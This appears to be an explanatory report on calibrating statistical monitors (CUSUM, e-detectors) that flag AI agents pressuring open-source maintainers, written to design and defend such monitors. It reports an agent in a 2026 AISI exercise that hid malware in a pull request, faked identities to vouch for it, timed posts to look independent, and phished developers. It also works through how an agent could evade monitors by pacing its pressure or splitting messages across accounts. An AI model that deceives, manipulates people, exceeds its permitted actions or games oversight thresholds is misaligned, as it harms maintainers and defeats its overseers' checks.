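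| h = 6 | about 2,570 | 78 | 12 | Interaction 20 |
| h = 7 | about 7,000 | 28 | 14 | Interaction 20 |
| h = 8 | about 19,000 | 10 | 16 | None |

At a threshold of h = 8, half the alarms would be correct if the monitor still caught all ten escalations. But it would miss the sample history and probably more than half of the escalations like it.

### Why a long average can mislead

Very different patterns of false alarms can have the same average run length. The simplest example in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) is a detector that raises a false alarm at the first observation with probability one half, and otherwise at the seventh. Its average run length is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, although half of all histories have a false alarm immediately.

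In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei asked whether the average run length, the mean number of interactions before a false alarm, is always informative. It is least informative when some calm histories are much quieter than others. The quiet ones may go for thousands of interactions without an alarm, which can raise the average almost without limit.

Estimating baselines from few interactions produces this kind of mixture. Suppose the monitor estimates each baseline from 25 calm interactions and uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. By a rough calculation, the average run length across all histories rises from 930 to more than 5,000, because agents whose baselines were estimated too high almost never set off an alarm. But baselines estimated too low make early false alarms about two and a half times as common. A platform whose histories last 20 interactions would therefore have more false alarms despite the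 longer average run length.

*Modeling and detecting change in temporal networks* (2016) describes the same variation among users of a control chart. It reports similar performance with baselines of 25, 50 and 1,000 networks, but it compares methods by the mean of the average run lengths, which can be acceptable even when some users get far more false alarms than others.

It is safer to set the threshold by the probability of a false alarm within a stated number of interactions. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for a chart that monitors the spread of a process. The design allows a 25% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 observations. At that same 25% chance, the average run length is about 3,450 if the normal spread is known and about 6,800 if it has to be estimated. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative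 criterion?"* (2008), a reply to Mei's paper, also proposes local limits on the probability of a false alarm.

Factories that make small batches have a related problem, because inspection ends with the batch. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) replaces the average run length with a truncated version, which counts a batch of I inspections without an alarm as a run length of I + 1. A typical target is a truncated average of I. For a history of 20 interactions with the same false-alarm chance at each one, this target allows a false alarm in about 9% of calm histories, or more than 900 out of 10,000.

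### Heavy tails and clustered scores

The published run lengths assume normally distributed scores. Real pressure scores probably have heavier tails, because most messages are mild and a few are very harsh. If the scores follow, for example, a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 3 on single scores has an average run length of about 170, compared with 740 for normal scores. The CUSUM also gives more false alarms, because a single score of 5.5 or more is enough to set it off. Such scores occur about once in 2,300 interactions under this t distribution and almost never under a normal one.

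Clustering can increase false alarms even more, as the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5 showed. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory where an average run length of 370 would mean one false alarm about every 12 hours of production. But the factory's measurements were correlated, and standard charts would have stopped production far more often than the rules already in use.

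Dependence between scores weakens a guarantee on the average time to a false alarm more than it weakens a bound on the probability of one. If each interaction has a false-alarm probability of α, the chance of a false alarm within m interactions is at most mα, however the scores depend on one another. According to *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026), the guaranteed average run length without further assumptions is only 1/(2α) + 1/2. For normal scores with an alarm limit of 3, this guarantees an average of 371 interactions, about half the 740 expected when scores are independent.

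### Replaying calm histories

An operator with enough old records can avoid most of these assumptions by running the detector on histories known to be calm. For each history, the operator estimates the baseline exactly as the live monitor would, because a better baseline would make the threshold too low. The operator then replays the scores in their original order, since shuffling them would destroy the clustering, and records the highest value the CUSUM reaches in 20 interactions. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is the value that only 1% of the histories exceed.

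Setting the threshold from calm histories takes a lot of data. With 1,000 calm histories, only ten lie above the 1% threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. A rate of 0.1% requires many thousands of histories. The operator should also check the threshold on histories that were not used to set it.

Choosing the calm histories is harder than the arithmetic. If the operator replays only histories that raised no alarm in an earlier monitor, the replay set leaves out heated but harmless ones, and the new threshold will be too low for them. The set therefore has to include arguments that reviewers have read and judged acceptable.

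### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives a threshold that can be set without replay. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution. For scores with a fixed range, it needs only an upper limit on the average calm score.

The building block is the e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. It works like the payout on a one-unit bet against the claim that the agent is calm. If the claim is true, such bets make no profit on average, so a large payout is evidence against it.

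Suppose a judge rates each message from 0 to 10, and x is the rating divided by 10. Calm messages have an expected x of at most m₀ = 0.2. For each message, the payout is

L = 1 + λ(x − 0.2),

where λ is the size of the bet and lies between 0 and 5. If the expected x is at most 0.2, the expected payout is at most 1. With λ = 2, a rating of 2 pays 1.0, a rating of 6 pays 1.8, and a rating of 0 pays 0.6.

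The change could start at any interaction, so the monitor places a new one-unit bet at each one and reinvests all earlier winnings. The total value of the bets is

M_n = (M_{n−1} + 1) × L_n, with M_0 = 0.

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion with payouts in place of likelihood ratios. The ratings below are made up.

| Interaction | Rating | Payout L | Total M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | (0 + 1) × 1.0 = 1.0 |
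| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | (1.0 + 1) × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | (1.6 + 1) × 1.4 = 3.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.6 | (3.6 + 1) × 1.6 = 7.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.8 | (7.4 + 1) × 1.8 = 15.2 |

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A. It stakes one unit per interaction, so if the agent is calm, M averages at most n after n interactions. The same bound holds when the monitor stops at the alarm, so the average value of M at that point is at most the average number of interactions so far. Since M is at least A at the alarm, the average number of interactions before a false alarm must be at least A.

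The same argument limits the probability of an early false alarm. If the monitor stops at interaction m or at the alarm, whichever comes first, M averages at most m over calm histories. M is at least A whenever there is a false alarm, so the probability of one is at most m/A. Limiting that probability to 1% over 20 interactions requires A = 20/0.01 = 2,000. With that threshold, 10,000 calm histories would produce at most 100 false alarms on average.

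Ramdas proved in an August 2026 paper that the limit also holds when the length of monitoring depends on the scores. The chance of a false alarm is then at most the average length divided by A. Real histories rarely end on schedule, because a maintainer may walk away from a heated exchange or a reviewer may keep watching an agent that looks suspicious. If calm histories average 20 interactions, the 1% limit still applies. Ramdas also proved that every alarm rule with this property can be written as an e-detector. The lottery can't be, because with A = 4 its chance of a false alarm at the first observation exceeds the 25% limit.

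The guarantee depends on the calm limit, m₀, being right at every interaction, given everything that came before. If a calm agent's expected rating rises to 3 after a heated exchange, m₀ has to be at least 0.3. Clustering therefore requires a higher calm limit, which makes real escalation harder to detect. A change of scorer can also break the guarantee by raising a calm agent's expected rating above the limit.

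### What the guarantee costs in delay

In the example above, if every rating after the fifth were also 6, the e-detector would reach 2,000 at interaction 14. A CUSUM with a baseline mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 would raise its alarm at interaction 4. The e-detector is slower because it allows for any calm behaviour with an average of at most 2, including an agent that scores 0 four times out of five and 10 otherwise. A larger bet of λ = 5 would bring the alarm forward to interaction 9, but a single rating of 0 would then erase all the evidence so far. Shin and colleagues therefore spread the money over several bet sizes.

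They tested the method on eight seasons of point margins from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined poor form as an average margin of −1 or less, assumed that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set A to 1,000, more than ten seasons of games. The e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. A delay of several dozen games is acceptable for a basketball team, but most of the relationships considered here would end within that many interactions.

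The extra delay is small if the scores are normal and the baseline is known. The ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts statistic is then an e-detector. On the sample history it reaches 1,869 at interaction 19 and about 6,200 at interaction 20, so a threshold of 2,000 raises the alarm one interaction later than the CUSUM does. Under these conditions, the actual chance of a false alarm within 20 interactions is roughly 0.2%, below the 1% limit.

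But the baseline is usually unknown. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, July 2026) addresses this with a detector that calculates M separately for every possible baseline and uses the smallest result, so it raises an alarm only when no single unchanging baseline can explain the scores. Both guarantees still hold. In simulations with A = 1,000 and 500 scores before the change, the detector took 17.3 scores on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. An earlier method for unknown baselines took 28.5, and the formula log(A)/D gives 13.8.

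Delays are much longer with yes-or-no scores. Saha and Ramdas simulated a rise in the share of yeses from 30% to 50%, with A = 100,000. The median delay was 153 scores when the old rate was known and 314 when the detector had to estimate it, even with about 3,500 scores before the change. With a known baseline, the median was only 28 for scores that clustered closely around their new average of 0.5, which is another reason to prefer a graded scale to a yes-or-no label.

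Some operators may want a stricter promise, such as at most a 1% chance that a calm history ever has a false alarm, however long it runs. E-detectors can provide this by giving later starting points smaller stakes, but the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Early changes may also become undetectable. If the baseline is unknown and the change comes after T scores, Saha and Ramdas prove that the chance of ever detecting it is at most

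(T × D + log 2) / log(1/α),

where α is the permitted lifetime chance of a false alarm and D measures how strongly a calm score contradicts the new behaviour (0.5 for normal scores and a shift of one standard deviation). With α = 1% and two calm scores before the change, the limit is 37%, no matter how long the raised pressure lasts. The detector has no way to distinguish an agent that changed almost at once from one that was always like that. In the xz campaign, Kumar's record did not contain even two calm messages.

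An operator could make the opposite trade and accept more false alarms at the start. Ramdas compares two limits on single scores, both with an average run length of 100. The first keeps the false-alarm chance at 1% per interaction, while the second allows 10% at the first interaction and about 0.9% afterwards. If an agent's scores are raised by one standard deviation from the start, the second limit raises an alarm at the first interaction 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first limit. Across 10,000 new histories, though, the second limit would also produce about 1,000 false alarms at the first interaction.

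### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

None of these guarantees determines what share of alarms are correct. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that fixing the average run length of every stream controls roughly the number of false alarms in a period. A reviewer may care more about the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged histories that did not change.

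Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that the two aims conflict. Suppose no agent ever changes and a reviewer waits for the first alarm. If the average run length is finite, an alarm eventually comes, and every history it flags is flagged wrongly. The false discovery rate is then 100%, even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 observations on average.

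One proposed procedure keeps the false discovery rate, divided by the expected monitoring time, at or below a chosen level α. It runs an e-detector on each of K histories and flags j of them if at least j have a total of K/(jα) or more. Keeping the false discovery rate to 50% over an expected 20 interactions requires α = 0.5/20 = 0.025. With 10,000 histories, a lone escalating agent would need a total of 400,000, while ten escalating together would need 40,000 each. The sample history reaches about 6,200. A platform that wants a guarantee that half of its flags are right will therefore miss most escalations as short as the one in the sample.

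This procedure monitors a fixed set of streams. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) covers networks whose set of active sensors changes, which is closer to a platform where relationships begin and end every day.

### Justified complaints

Some alarms correctly detect rising pressure but flag an agent that arguably did nothing wrong. For example, an agent might report a security hole and get no answer. It writes again a week later, then warns that users are at risk, then says it will publish the details if nobody replies by the end of the month. Any good detector should flag this rise in pressure, but many maintainers would say the agent did the right thing.

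A higher threshold doesn't solve this problem. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) reports a similar result in patients who had survived a heart attack. At one threshold, the average run length was about 180 measurements, so about 28% of patients with no change should have had an alarm within their first 60 measurements. Among the patients who lived, 39% did. A much higher threshold lowered the expected figure to 5%, but 23% of those who lived still had an alarm. The paper concludes that their potassium levels also change, though less than in patients who died. Calibration therefore removes alarms caused by chance but leaves those caused by real, harmless changes.

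A reviewer needs to see both sides of an exchange to tell a justified complaint from harmful pressure. They can then check whether the other person ever answered, whether the agent's claims are true, and whether the agent calmed down after a reply. The kind of leverage also matters. A deadline for fixing a security hole concerns the software, whereas Ens commented on Collin's health. An agent can be right about the facts and still apply harmful pressure. Kumar was right that Jia Tan's patch had gone unmerged for a month, and Collin had already apologised for being slow.

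It seems safer to leave the score alone and show the reviewer the number of unanswered requests. Using a higher baseline after an unanswered request would avoid flagging the agent with the security report, but it would also make the score less sensitive to pressure when manipulation is most likely to begin, after someone has failed to give the agent what it wants.

Many agents have a person behind them, who may lose access to a project or a reputation built over years if a program wrongly flags a dispute. Contributors who see this happen may stop reporting problems that maintainers would rather not hear about. Maintainers could also cause alarms by ignoring someone until that person's messages become sharp. When false alarms are frequent, reviewers learn to dismiss the next one without reading it.

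### Matching the response to the odds

If p is the probability that an alarm is right, a response is worth making when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost if wrong).

With one alarm in 15 right, the harm prevented has to be more than 14 times the cost of a mistake.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is wrong | Protection when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore the history with a stronger model | A little computing | None until someone acts on the result |
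| Have a person read the history | Some minutes of work and some loss of privacy | Depends on how soon the person reads it |
| Hold the agent's next message for approval | A delay, which could matter for a security report | Stops the next message |
| Warn the person receiving the messages | Suspicion of an innocent contributor | Helps them resist, but the messages continue |
| Suspend the agent's account | Lost work, and a public accusation if others notice | Stops messages from that account |

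Reading a flagged history is easy to justify even at low precision. If each review takes ten minutes, 150 alarms take 25 hours, or two and a half hours for each of the ten real escalations. Holding one message for a few hours may also be reasonable if urgent security reports can be sent another way. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 14 innocent agents for each guilty one.

Reviewing alarms before any suspension changes those odds. Suppose, as a made-up example, that reviewers recognise nine of the ten real escalations and clear 95% of the 140 false alarms. They would confirm 16 cases, but seven of those would be false alarms, so a suspension should still be temporary and open to appeal. The platform could also use the reviewers' verdicts to estimate how often agents really escalate. Reviewers would then need to check a random sample of histories without alarms as well, because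 otherwise the estimate would leave out escalations that the monitor missed.

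## Can an agent avoid detection by pacing itself or changing accounts?

An agent that knew the alarm threshold could keep its scores low enough to stay under it, or divide its messages among several accounts. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline limits how much pressure an agent can apply while pacing itself, but it protects much less against changing accounts if the monitor keeps a separate history for each account.

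### The cap on undetected pressure

The limit follows from Page's recursion, in which the cumulative sum S_n is never less than S_{n−1} + z_n − k. Over any n interactions in a row, the sum starts at zero or higher, gains every score and loses at most k each time. At the end,

cumulative sum ≥ total of the n scores − nk.

Without an alarm, the cumulative sum is below h, so

total of the n scores < nk + h

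average score < k + h/n.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, to avoid an alarm, an agent must average less than 0.75 standard deviations above the baseline mean over any 20 interactions and less than 0.525 over any 200. On the made-up scale from 0 to 10 used earlier, with a baseline mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, its average rating over 200 messages would have to stay below 2.42.

The cap follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if scores are clustered or heavy-tailed, or the agent knows k, h and its own running total. Average run lengths depend on much stronger assumptions.

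| Detector | Cap on the average over 5 interactions | Over 20 | Over 200 | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3 on single scores | 3 | 3 | 3 | about 740 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.525 | about 930 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.275 | about 140 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8.4 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 0.292 | about 930 |

Lowering the allowance k alone tightens the cap everywhere but makes false alarms more than six times as frequent. Raising h to compensate restores the average run length and keeps nearly all of the long-run benefit, but loosens the cap on short bursts. The lower allowance also leaves less room for error in the baseline. If the baseline is a fifth of a standard deviation too low, the average run length in the last row falls to about 130.

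Most agents could not get close to the cap without setting off an alarm, because they can't control the scorer's noise. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an agent whose underlying mean was 0.5 would set one off after about 38 interactions on average. Without noise, it could continue at that level indefinitely.

Engineers have made similar comparisons for attackers who feed false sensor readings to a control system without triggering an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compared a CUSUM with a test that judges each reading separately. At false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the single-reading test had a bound at least twice as high on how far such an attacker could push the system. In *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), tests on single readings or fixed windows did better than a CUSUM only at false-alarm rates of about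 40% or more, which are too high to be useful in practice.

The cap limits the net total, so an agent can offset harsh messages with unusually mild ones. A monitor can reduce this offsetting by treating every score below −1 as −1, which raises a calm agent's average by only 0.08. The cap also applies only to what the scorer measures, so it doesn't limit a polite request that an agent repeats for months.

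### Baselines that an agent can move

A rolling baseline has no equivalent cap, because it rises when scores rise steadily. With a window of eight scores, an agent could raise its expected score by 0.1 standard deviations per interaction until it reached the top of the scale, and the expected gap between its score and the baseline would never exceed 0.45 standard deviations.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) analysed this weakness in computer security in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector averages past data, flags anything too far from the average, and adds new data to the average as it arrives. An attacker can therefore gradually move the average towards behaviour that the detector would originally have flagged. If the detector averages all past data, the amount of data the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. If it averages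 only a fixed number of recent points, the amount grows in proportion to that distance, which makes the attack easy.

They proved that an attacker's progress can be strictly limited by restricting both the share of the data that the attacker supplies and the number of false alarms the attack may cause before someone intervenes. Tests on real web traffic and attacks agreed with their bounds. In a private history, the agent supplies every score, so restricting its share is impossible. A baseline shared among a hundred agents would restrict each agent's share, and a frozen baseline avoids the problem altogether.

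### How much harm faint pressure can do

The cap limits the average pressure but not how long it lasts. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that when an opponent adapts to the false-alarm limit, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the average run length rather than to its logarithm. But the change has to become fainter as the run length grows, so the risk depends on whether pressure that weak can hurt anyone.

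Whether fainter pressure does more damage before it is detected depends on how harm adds up. If an agent's mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm after about 10 messages, by which time the extra pressure totals about 10 standard deviations. A rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 140 messages to detect, and the total is about 36. If harm is proportional to the total, the fainter pressure does more than three times as much damage. If harm grows with the square of the rise, so that one harsh message hurts more than several slightly curt ones, the fainter pressure does slightly less damage.

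Ramtin and colleagues also calculate total damage. Their result implies that if the damage per message is proportional to the rise, the worst total grows with the square root of the average run length. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer could therefore let through about ten times as much pressure. Their formulas apply to very long run lengths, but they show a drawback of strict thresholds that can't be seen from detection delays for sudden changes.

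There appears to be no published measurement of how months of barely raised pressure affect a person. The nearest case is the xz campaign. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) describes it as sustained pressure that gradually pushed Collin to give up control. But the campaign's later messages made open demands, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a rise too faint to notice.

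### The UK AI Security Institute incident, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent used several fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project. This happened during a hacking exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code accepted, so they were not separate breaches, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

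That agent wrongly believed the project was connected to its exercise. It opened a pull request that fixed a real bug but also contained hidden malware. Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanner, and interviewed Sinan Can Demir, a student who had posted a public warning about the code. The agent denied the accusation from its first account. It then created a second account, supposedly belonging to a German engineer named Lena Brandt, and used it to vouch for the code and press the maintainer to accept it. Demir told Reuters the replies made him “second-guess” his accusation. He checked the code again with a chatbot and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the pull request.

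The agent took care to make the accounts look unconnected. It planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial “so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated”, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Incident Report*. The first account later thanked the second for its independent verification. The agent also emailed the developers under false identities, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The whole sequence took about 34 hours.

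The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, although AISI found similar behaviour in runs without that fault. AISI also can't tell whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people, because AISI had only summaries of the agent's reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

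### Histories per account and per target

A monitor that kept one history per account would have divided this campaign into several short records, each with its own cumulative sum starting at zero and no calm period to supply a baseline. The cap would then apply to each account separately. If J accounts send n messages between them without an alarm, the total is limited only to

nk + Jh.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an agent sending 20 messages from one account has to keep their total score below 15 to avoid detection. Splitting the messages across five accounts raises that limit to 35, which raises the limit on the average score from 0.75 to 1.75.

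Keeping one history per target pools every message that person receives, whoever sends it. A new account then no longer starts a new sum, so the limit of nk + h applies again. In the xz campaign, this would have put all eight messages from Kumar and Ens into one record without anyone having to prove the accounts were linked.

Rovatsos, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2020) give the theory for this kind of pooling in *Quickest Detection of Moving Anomalies in Sensor Networks*. They study a disturbance that moves from sensor to sensor, so no single sensor is affected for long. At each step, their detector calculates a likelihood ratio for every possible location of the disturbance, averages the ratios and feeds the result into Page's recursion. If all sensors behave alike, this detector has the shortest possible worst-case delay for its average run length.

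Suppose five accounts each send one message in a given week, and at most one of them is applying pressure. One message scores 2.0 and the other four score 0. For a shift of one standard deviation, the likelihood ratio is e^1.5, or 4.5, for the first account and e^(−0.5), or 0.6, for each of the others. The average across all five accounts is 1.4, so the week's evidence that one of them is applying pressure is only 1.4 to 1. If the monitor had been set in advance to watch only the first account, the evidence would have been 4.5 to 1.

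The proof assumes that every sensor reports at every step and that the number affected is known, but people write at irregular times. *Quickest Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks With Unlabeled Samples* (2022) drops a different assumption, that the detector knows which sensor sent which reading, which is closer to a case where account names are little help in identifying who is writing. Its detector also averages over the possibilities, and its delay approaches the best achievable as false alarms become very rare.

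Pooling works less well when the target is popular, because ordinary messages from other people lower the average score. If one message in five scores 2 and the rest average 0, the pooled average is 0.4, which is below the allowance of 0.5, so the cumulative sum tends to fall. Pooling only messages about the same request would reduce this problem. In the AISI incident, that would mean pooling everything posted about the one pull request, including the replies to Demir, who was not the maintainer.

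Pooling would still not have been enough there if the score measured only tone. In its endorsement, the second account calmly said it had reviewed the code and found no malware. The most forceful message in the thread was probably Demir's warning, which was true. A tone-based monitor could therefore have flagged the only person protecting the project. A separate count of new accounts backing the same request would have been a better signal.

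Some cases need a history for each account instead. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent, Kai Gritun, that opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories within two weeks. Most projects would have received only one, so only the account's history would show the volume. Several agents can also use the same account. During AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that agents in other runs found and used.

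### Unrelated critics

Keeping one history per target can cause unrelated people to be flagged as a campaign. Suppose a faulty release breaks ten users' programs, and each user sends the target one annoyed message that scores 1.0. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, each message adds 0.5 to the cumulative sum, so the tenth sets off an alarm. No user did anything wrong, and keeping a separate history for each user would have raised no alarm.

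The maintainer may still need help. Another volunteer could answer the messages for a few days, or the project could delay any decision that the messages demand. The project could do either without deciding whether the accounts are connected, which it would have to do before suspending them.

Evidence that links accounts or marks them as suspicious is still too weak to support accusations. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched contribution records from xz and similar projects for newcomers who had approved their own code without review. Successive filters reduced 1,996 users to four. One was Jia Tan, and the other three appeared to be legitimate contributors, including one who had become principal maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Nealon chose some of the filters after seeing the results, so a new search would probably do worse. Because the method looks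 for unusual code contributions, it would also have missed Kumar and Ens, who applied pressure by email.

Writing style offers little more help in linking accounts. Welsh and colleagues grouped Jia Tan's GitHub posts by features such as sentence length and punctuation. Two groups fitted best, which they took as a sign that two people might have shared the account. But the algorithm divides any set of posts into as many groups as the user requests, and one person can write differently about different subjects. Welsh and colleagues also note that the accounts that pressed Collin left few messages to analyse. Language models can change style on request, so a difference in style between two accounts is weak evidence that they are unconnected.

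### Defences against pacing and new accounts

The cap of nk + h grows with the number of messages, so limiting the messages also limits the total. If an agent may send at most 20 messages about one request before a person has to approve more, the total stays below 15. This limit also works against polite repetition, because it does not depend on the score.

A monitor can also check the average over the whole history at fixed intervals. After 200 interactions, three standard deviations of the average is 0.21, below the CUSUM's cap of 0.525. This check would catch steady, faint pressure that stayed under the CUSUM's threshold. But it needs an accurate baseline. If the baseline is too low by a fifth of a standard deviation, the check would flag an unchanged agent more than 40% of the time.

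Running several CUSUMs with different allowances also lowers the long-run cap, because an agent has to stay below every threshold. With allowances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and thresholds raised to keep the overall false-alarm rate about the same, the cap on the average is 1.6 over 5 interactions, 0.78 over 20 and 0.30 over 200. The short-run caps are slightly looser than those of a single CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, but the cap over 200 interactions is more than 40% lower.

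Keeping the settings secret gives less protection than it seems to. An agent could learn roughly where a threshold lies from the messages that get it blocked, and an open-source project may publish its monitoring code anyway. Secrecy also makes it harder for someone wrongly flagged to appeal. Kloft and Laskov follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a security system should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works. An operator can therefore withhold the exact settings but should choose them assuming the agent knows them.

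Restricting new accounts makes them less useful to an agent trying to avoid detection. In the AISI incident, GitHub's hold on first-time contributors stopped the project's automatic checks from running on the pull request until someone approved them. A monitor can similarly restrict a new account by starting its cumulative sum at 2.5 instead of 0, which lowers the account's cap from nk + 5 to nk + 2.5. About 4% of harmless new accounts would then set off an alarm before their sum first returned to zero.

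The best place to keep the history is often where the agent runs. A project sees only account names, but the operator can record everything the agent sends under any name, so it doesn't have to guess which accounts are linked. AISI had these records but noticed the incident only when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. AISI is now building monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This defence fails when the operator is directing the pressure.

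### Pacing and persistence

Nothing published about the AISI incident shows the agent deliberately keeping its pressure below a detector's threshold. AISI concluded that the agent “pursued its goal persistently”, and the news site DHInsights reports that it stopped trying to manipulate people only when it reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text it could process. The agent did time one post deliberately, but it did so to make two accounts look independent. The whole effort took less than two days. This account of the agent's motives may change, because Anthropic plans its own assessment of the transcripts and AISI intends to work with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on an outside review.

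An agent that merely persists will keep adding to its cumulative sum, and limiting repeated requests may be enough to stop it. But if an agent is pacing itself, the absence of alerts is no longer good evidence that it is behaving well, so the operator should also review its other work.

Scores alone can't establish whether an agent is pacing itself, but they can help identify which messages to read. With k = 0.5, a calm agent's cumulative sum reaches 4 about once in 335 interactions. If a sum climbs to 4 several times within 200 interactions and each time falls back before reaching 5, someone should read the messages. The agent may be pacing itself, or the other person may be slow to reply, with each reply calming the agent.
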